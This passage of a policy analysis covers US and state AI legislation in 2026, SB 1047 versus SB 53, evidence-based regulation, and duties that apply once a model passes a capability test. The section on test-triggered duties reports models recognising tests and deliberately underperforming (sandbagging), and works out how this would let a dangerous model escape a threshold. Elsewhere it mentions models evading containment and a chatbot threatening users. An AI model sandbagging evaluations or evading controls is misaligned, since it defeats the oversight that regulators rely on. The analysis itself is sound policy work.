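Congress had little time to act. When Solender wrote on 11 September, the House was due to sit for four more days before a six-week recess and the November elections. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called for "decisive congressional action immediately", but many of his colleagues were already talking about 2027. By 16 September, the window for legislating before the elections was "essentially shut", according to *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

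The calendar does not fully explain Congress's inaction. Johnson found time in the House's last week for a narrow AI bill on data centres, so he could probably have scheduled a vote on testing frontier models if he had wanted one. By the end of the month, the only action Congress seemed at all likely to take was a weak measure on AI's electricity costs, according to News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026). Voters see their electricity bills every month, and many towns were fighting new data centres.

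Democrats won the midterms, and their majorities take over in January 2027. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, thinks the result could bring a federal standard, tougher oversight and closer ties with Europe, but will not end the patchwork of state laws. In early December a federal standard was still only a possibility. California's frontier safety law was already in force, New York's was due to follow on 1 January 2027, and the federal government relied on voluntary reviews and the voluntary accord.

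Bills lapse if they have not passed when the old Congress ends in January, so every sponsor in the table will have to start again. New committee chairs can then hold hearings on the bills and demand documents from AI companies without the president's agreement. If Trump vetoes a bill, however, Congress can override him only with two thirds of each chamber, which means 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate when everyone votes. Democrats would need many Republican votes to reach that. A more realistic route is to attach AI rules to a defence or spending bill that Trump wants to sign.

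#### Who would be in charge?

Members also disagree about which department should handle AI safety. Obernolte and Trahan chose the Department of Commerce, which Trahan said would keep AI safety "out in the open" and away from the security agencies. Ted Lieu and Moran would give the shutdown power to Homeland Security, and Hawley and Blumenthal would put testing in the Department of Energy. Different congressional committees oversee these departments, and each committee has a reason to prefer the bill that adds to its own responsibilities.

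Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a bipartisan committee on AI. Lieu had already suggested the idea privately to House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance of happening, but some members resented it because it might take work away from existing committees. In September, Jeffries had not decided whether to create one if his party won.

The anonymous Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported a special committee because it would save other members' staff from having to learn about AI. This is a fair argument in an institution with so few technical advisers. But members outside the committee might still know very little about AI when they vote on its advice. Special committees in the House also often can investigate but not send bills to the floor, so this one might produce a good report while the older committees kept control of legislation.

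### What attention can and cannot do

The sequence of events might suggest that the warnings achieved nothing, but it is too early to conclude that. A bill becomes law only if leaders allow a vote, both chambers pass it and the president signs it. If $v$, $s$ and $g$ are the probabilities of these steps, each assuming that the earlier ones have happened, then

$$P(\text{law}) = v \times s \times g.$$

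Suppose a safety bill has a 5% chance of getting a vote under leaders who oppose it and an 80% chance under leaders who favour it. If it gets a vote, public warnings raise its chance of passing from 30% to 60%. There is a 20% chance that the president would sign it. All these numbers are invented.

| Leaders | Without warnings | With warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Oppose the bill | 0.3% | 0.6% |
| Favour the bill | 4.8% | 9.6% |

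The same warnings add 0.3 percentage points under hostile leaders and 4.8 points under friendly ones. If members still care about extinction in 2027, the warnings of September 2026 could matter much more than they did that autumn. The president remains the main obstacle whether or not they do. Raising his probability of signing from 20% to 80% would lift the last figure from 9.6% to about 38%.

That probability depends on the bill, since Trump doesn't oppose every rule that involves AI. In May 2025 he signed the Take It Down Act, which made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The House had passed it 409 to 2. The victims of such images were easy to identify, and the act imposed no requirements on the companies that train frontier models.

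### The same fear with two remedies

Two California bills responded to much the same fear about AI with different remedies, and only the second became law. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener to prevent AI from causing mass casualties or enormous damage. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, another Wiener bill about catastrophic risks from the most advanced models.

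| Requirement | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 (signed) |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety plan | Yes | Yes |
| Protect whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Report serious incidents | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Be able to shut the model down | Yes | No |
| Hire an outside auditor every year | Yes | No |
| Withhold a model that poses an unreasonable risk of catastrophe | Yes | No |

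In his veto message, Newsom agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he objected that SB 1047 covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used to make important decisions or handle sensitive data.

That explanation doesn't fit well with what he did next, because SB 53 also singles out models trained with huge amounts of computing power and places its heaviest duties only on developers with revenue above $500 million. The larger difference is that SB 1047 could have stopped a company from releasing a product, while SB 53 mostly requires companies to write down what they are doing and report what goes wrong.

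Other things had changed as well. After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice, and their report recommended transparency, which gave him a respectable reason to sign a transparency bill. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, whereas OpenAI had opposed SB 1047. Models had also become more capable, so some of the people involved may have been more worried in 2025 than in 2024. Two bills are too few to separate these causes, but they show that a governor who accepts the warnings may still reject a strict remedy and then accept a lighter one.

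Congress now has versions of both California bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. The Lieu–Moran bill revives SB 1047's shutdown requirement as a kill switch and adds a federal power to use it. The Obernolte–Trahan draft follows SB 53 closely, including its $500 million revenue threshold and its definition of catastrophe as more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. California's experience suggests that the Obernolte–Trahan draft should be much easier to pass. Jeffries has cited Trahan's work as an example of what his party is doing on AI.

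But the federal draft would preempt state laws, which a state bill like SB 53 could not do. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes preemption if the federal standard is too weak, and some safety groups that like the draft's attention to catastrophic risk oppose it for the same reason. Removing preemption would please them but take away much of what the bill offers companies and the White House. Its sponsors could instead keep preemption and strengthen the bill's duties until Cantwell accepted preemption, for example by making the accord's outside audits compulsory. The six companies whose leaders signed the accord would find it awkward to object to that requirement.

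## How can lawmakers decide while the dispute is unsettled?

Lawmakers can pass rules before the dispute is settled if those rules would be worth having whichever of the two legislators is right. Most such rules require companies to disclose what their systems can do and what has gone wrong with them. Lawmakers can also agree in advance on stricter rules that take effect only if a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. Some people object to this approach because they want a pause, and others because they want no new rules.

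### The evidence dilemma

AI's abilities can change within months, while evidence about their effects takes much longer to collect. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this an "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley summit. A government that acts early may entrench an ineffective rule, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI similarly warns in its *Preliminary Report*, which the United Nations published in July 2026, that clear evidence may arrive too late to be useful.

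Legislatures are slow, which makes this worse. Suppose a parliament needs 24 months to pass a law and put it into force, and a dangerous ability arrives ten months after the first clear sign of it. If lawmakers wait for the sign, people go 14 months without protection. The EU's AI Act shows that the risks of acting too late and too early are both real. Its duties for hiring software will start more than six years after the Commission proposed them, yet the Commission made its proposal too early to anticipate ChatGPT.

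The dilemma is much milder for harms that have already happened. Lawmakers who want police to check a facial recognition match before arresting someone can point to people police have wrongly arrested. Lawmakers lack that kind of evidence about AI escaping human control.

### How much evidence is enough?

In 2024 the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that AI policy should follow scientific understanding. They wanted a high standard of evidence for the risks before governments adopt a "highly committal" policy, meaning roughly one that is costly or hard to reverse. This is sensible for bans and licences, which can block useful products and protect nobody if they rest on a wrong guess about the risk. They also asked for research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do without it. Restricting a chatbot prevents very little if a would-be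 poisoner could get the same information from a library book.

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, agree that evidence is indispensable but think that demanding too much of it before regulating can become a reason for delay. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. When Microsoft's Bing chatbot began threatening users in February 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on its causes. Researchers also study what is easy to measure, so they know more about a model's openly offensive remarks than about its subtler biases.

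A good record can also mislead. Casper and colleagues recall that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times before it exploded in 1986, and that those successes led engineers to neglect warnings. If every launch had carried a 10% risk of disaster, nine safe ones in a row would still have happened with probability

$$0.9^{9} \approx 0.39.$$

Casper and colleagues' historical argument is weaker. They print a doctor's 1965 testimony to Congress on tobacco beside a 2024 letter from members of Congress opposing California's SB 1047, and invite readers to guess which is which. The two sound alike, but the comparison leaves out cases where people asked for more evidence before acting on an alarm and the alarm proved false. Casper and colleagues add that five of the 17 authors had industry ties that the 2024 article did not disclose. That complaint is fair, but it doesn't weaken the argument about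 costly rules.

People have cited a lack of evidence to oppose rules on both catastrophic harm and discrimination. The 2024 letter said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models could cause mass casualties. Jacob Helberg, a policy adviser at Stanford, opposed rules on AI discrimination by saying there had been no "massive evidence" of a problem.

Defenders of evidence-based policy reply that they want governments to produce evidence, not wait for it, so the two camps are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after his veto, had to explain the difference between "evidence-based" and "evidence-generating" policy because public comments showed confusion about it.

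Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with AI, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label is a process rule. Not knowing enough about an ingredient can be a good reason to postpone banning it, but it is a reason to require the label now. The distinction is useful, although a process rule can become substantive if a company may not sell a model until an auditor approves it. In February 2025 they listed 15 process rules that would produce evidence. By their count, the EU had fully adopted nine, and Britain and the United States one each.

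### Measures for either belief

A measure is justified under either belief if both legislators could vote for it for their own reasons. The table shows what each legislator might learn from five such measures. Both kinds of finding could appear at once, because AI is better at some tasks than others.

| Measure | Would support "close to superintelligence" | Would support "error-prone" |
|---|---|---|
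| Independent testing | Models beat experts on new, unpublished tasks | High scores fall sharply on an agency's own files |
| Incident reports | Models get around controls meant to contain them | Most reports concern ordinary mistakes |
| Whistleblower protection | A company has hidden a dangerous ability | A company has hidden poor results |
| Disclosure | Unreleased models do most of a company's research | Unreleased models are little better than public ones |
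| Duties triggered by a test | Models soon cross the threshold | Models stay below it for years |

#### Independent testing

Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models with the companies' consent. Illinois went further in one respect in July 2026, when it became the first US state to require a yearly outside audit, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). The requirement starts in January 2028 and covers frontier developers with more than $500 million in revenue, according to the law firm Latham & Watkins. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation of the law and $3 million for later ones.

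The Illinois auditor checks whether the company has complied with the law, not what a model can do. The company also hires the auditor, who may be lenient to keep next year's contract. A state could avoid this by choosing the auditor itself and charging the company for the audit.

Testing takes expert time and can delay a release, and the results may not predict how a model behaves in use. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which models trained to sound warm became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors, such as giving unsafe medical advice, but scored about the same on standard tests. An agency therefore has another reason to test a model on cases from its own work.

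#### Incident reports

The Illinois bill required frontier developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency agency and attorney general within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone was at imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to the Illinois Senate Democrats. California allows 15 days in ordinary cases, and the EU requires reports of serious incidents involving the most capable models. A company with few incidents will spend little on reporting, but the state will spend more because it needs staff who can understand the reports and follow them up.

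These duties apply only to the companies that build frontier models, so they would not require a benefits office to report that it had wrongly stopped payments to 200 people. Lawmakers will therefore learn more from the reports about the first legislator's fears than about the second's. Public agencies should also have to report wrongful decisions, along with the total number of decisions, because 200 mistakes in 1,000 cases are far worse than 200 in a million.

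A year without reports could mean either that nothing went wrong or that companies kept quiet about what did. The second possibility is one reason to protect employees who speak up.

#### Whistleblowers

California and Illinois both protect employees who raise safety concerns, and the Illinois law also creates confidential channels for reporting them, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. The protection requires little beyond the time to investigate complaints, some of which will be mistaken or malicious.

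Companies have a reason to avoid writing dangers down. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. A law that requires companies to document risks and protects anyone who reveals a gap in the documents would make problems harder to hide.

Whistleblowers are most useful for revealing facts about the present, such as a test result that a company left out. Jacob Coxon's warning about the end of the decade was a forecast, which a law could not have made easier to check, even if it could have made it safer for him to speak.

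#### Disclosure

In 2025, 12 companies published or updated plans for managing the risks of more capable models. Bengio and colleagues note that most such efforts are voluntary. California now requires large developers to publish these plans, and New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. People with different politics support this requirement. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from a think tank that generally favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. Brookings describes California's law as a way to gather information that later policy will need. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds signs of a consensus on published safety plans, despite the federal government's opposition to state rules.

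Publishing a plan takes little work for a company that already has one, though it risks revealing trade secrets or helping attackers. But each company writes its own promises, so a state that fines companies for breaking them rewards those that promise little. The plans also rarely set numerical limits on risk, which are normal in aviation and nuclear power.

Lawmakers would learn most from disclosure about unreleased models. Leading companies use more capable systems internally than they release, so outsiders debating superintelligence are arguing partly about systems they can't see. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, the Illinois law requires safety plans to cover the risks of using frontier models inside the company.

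#### Rules that expire

A sunset clause ends a rule on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This suits a subject that lawmakers expect to understand much better in three years. It also fits what *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) calls adaptive governance, in which institutions act on the best available evidence, state what they are unsure of, and revise their controls as they learn more.

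A law with a sunset clause should also order a public review, so that somebody collects evidence before the law expires. Sunset clauses make planning harder for companies and give lobbyists a fresh chance at every renewal. A legislature may also let a good rule expire because it can't agree or has lost interest. Congress let the ten-year federal ban on assault weapons lapse in 2004. In AI policy, the restrictions in New York and Los Angeles schools have end dates, and one bill pending in Congress would preempt state laws for only three years.

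### A duty triggered by a test

The two legislators could support the same strict rule, without either first persuading the other, if it applied only to models that reach a measured level of ability. The first would expect it to apply within months, and the second might expect it never to apply.

Some companies have made promises of this kind. Bengio and colleagues list xAI, which ties its safeguards to scores on public tests of dangerous abilities, and Magic, which says it will add protections or halt development if a model scores too high. Legislators have more often based their triggers on the computing power used to train a model, as in the EU. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that such triggers quickly go out of date and suggests regulating the largest developers as companies instead. Developers can now also improve results by letting a model compute for longer when it answers, which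 a trigger based on training does not capture.

An invented rule about cyberattacks on hospitals shows what such a duty needs.

1. **The test.** Government experts build 100 simulated hospital networks, keep the details secret, and give the model the tools a criminal would have. The model succeeds if it takes control of a network without human help.
2. **The threshold.** The duty applies if the model takes control of at least 30 networks.
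3. **Who measures.** A state institute runs the test on a version of the model without the safeguards that make it refuse harmful requests, because criminals may find a way around them.
4. **What follows.** For 90 days the company may offer the model only to hospitals and security firms, so that they can find and fix weaknesses before attackers have it.

Suppose lawmakers would tolerate a model that can take control of 25% of all such networks but would consider 35% dangerous. Chance alone will produce some wrong results. The table assumes that success on one network does not affect success on another.

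| Test | Tolerable model triggers the duty | Dangerous model escapes it |
|---|---|---|
| 100 networks, threshold 30 | 15% | 12% |
| 100 networks, threshold 25 | 54% | 1.2% |
| 400 networks, threshold 120 | 1.3% | 1.5% |

A lower threshold catches nearly every dangerous model but also delays more than half of the tolerable ones. That may be worthwhile if a 90-day delay does far less harm than an attack on hospitals. A longer test misses fewer dangerous models and delays fewer tolerable ones, but it costs four times as much to build.

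A longer test cannot correct for a model that underperforms on purpose. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, and that some have underperformed when tested in experiments. If the dangerous model recognises the test and deliberately fails on three in ten of the networks it could otherwise take over, its success rate drops to 24.5%. It then escapes the duty 88% of the time with 100 networks and more than 99% of the time with 400, so the bigger test makes officials more confident in the wrong answer. False alarms can also have systematic causes. The simulated networks might lack the staff who would notice an intruder in a real hospital, or their details might have leaked into the model's training data.

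The US government has already done something similar without a published threshold. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first released GPT-5.6 only to "trusted partners" because the government wanted time to assess its abilities. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict two models over their cyber abilities. *AISN #79* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that in August the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier models but kept the text secret. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, but if the threshold is also secret, nobody outside the government can tell whether a restriction was a false alarm or a release was a mistake.

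### Objections from both sides

People who want a pause can object that there may not be time to use the results of these measurements. If Yudkowsky and Soares are right that a superintelligence would kill everyone, an incident report filed within 72 hours would be useless. Published safety plans might even do harm by reassuring voters while development continues.

A pause would require much of what process rules would put in place. Governments would have to know who was training which AI systems, and would need tests to decide when development could safely resume. But this overlap doesn't help if the danger arrives before the evidence. In the threshold formula, process rules impose little burden but avert only a small share of the harm from a catastrophe. A lawmaker who thinks catastrophe is likely within a few years, and that a pause would work, should support a pause as well as process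 rules.

Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, argued in 2024 that governments should keep to existing rules until they understand the marginal risks of AI compared with ordinary computer systems. This argument has some force against bans, but it is close to circular when applied to testing and disclosure, because outsiders can't measure a model's marginal risk without access to it.

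The objection that process rules cost too much is stronger. Casper and colleagues answer that large developers have already promised to do most of what these rules require. That is less true of the audits Illinois requires, and Levi and colleagues describe a growing patchwork of state laws. The patchwork may be less troublesome than it sounds, since Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) finds that the three states' laws share the same basic template.

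Opponents also fear that paperwork requirements will lead to bans. Casper and colleagues reply that lawmakers would adopt stricter rules only if the new information persuaded them to. They are right in principle, but they assume that lawmakers will read the information calmly. One frightening report could lead to a bad ban, much as people abandon a good forecasting model after seeing it make a mistake.

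### How to judge a claim about AI's abilities

A lawmaker will hear many claims before any of these measures produce results. Coyne (2026), in *Cutting Through the AI Hype*, published by the University of Michigan, offers public bodies six groups of questions to ask before they buy an AI tool:

- What does the company claim, and how good is its evidence?
- Which independent evaluations exist, and can the organisation run its own test before committing?
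- Where did the data come from, and do they represent the people the organisation serves?
- What will the tool cost, including the work of overseeing it?
- Would a simpler process, or automation without AI, do the job?
- What happens if the tool fails?

The question about oversight is easy to forget, but a benefits office that buys a model to save caseworkers' time may need much of that time to check the model's recommendations. Coyne also warns that companies often describe what a product may do one day as if it could do it now. Coyne's view in January 2026 that AI was near the peak of its hype looks doubtful after the year's results in mathematics, but the questions are just as useful if that view was wrong.

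Those questions suit a purchase. For a general claim about what AI can do, a shorter procedure is enough:

1. **Who makes the claim?** Ask what they gain if people believe it, and how their earlier claims turned out. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) borrows a useful distinction from science policy between "issue advocates", who bring evidence that narrows the choice to the policy they favour, and "honest brokers", who bring evidence that widens it.
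2. **On what task?** Finding a flaw in software is different from exploiting it or repairing it.
3. **Against which human baseline?** Experts with their usual tools are a harder comparison than generalists without them.
4. **How consistently?** Ask how many attempts failed, and how many false alarms there were.
5. **Under what conditions of use?** A result from a competition or simulation may not hold in an ordinary office.

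In the summary of their report for policymakers, Bengio and colleagues write that an AI agent identified 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software in one competition. This claim is a good test case. There is good reason to trust the researchers, who are a large group, had full control over the text, and make no policy recommendations. But the task is narrower than it first sounds, because finding a vulnerability is only the first step in an attack.

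The summary gives no human baseline, so a reader can't tell whether a good security engineer would have found 50% or 95% of the flaws. It also omits the number of false alarms. If the agent flagged 1,000 supposed flaws (an invented figure) to find 77 real ones, an engineer would have to check about 13 reports for each real flaw. The result also comes from a single competition, which may have been easier or harder than defending a working hospital.

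The report also covers only evidence published before December 2025, and within months the US government was restricting models because of their cyber abilities. A legislator could reasonably conclude from the 77% figure that AI was already useful for finding software flaws by the end of 2025, and that today's models are probably better at it. The figure doesn't show whether attackers will outpace defenders, which Bengio and colleagues leave open. Before voting on a restriction, the legislator should ask for a newer test that also counts false alarms and the flaws a human team found in the same software.
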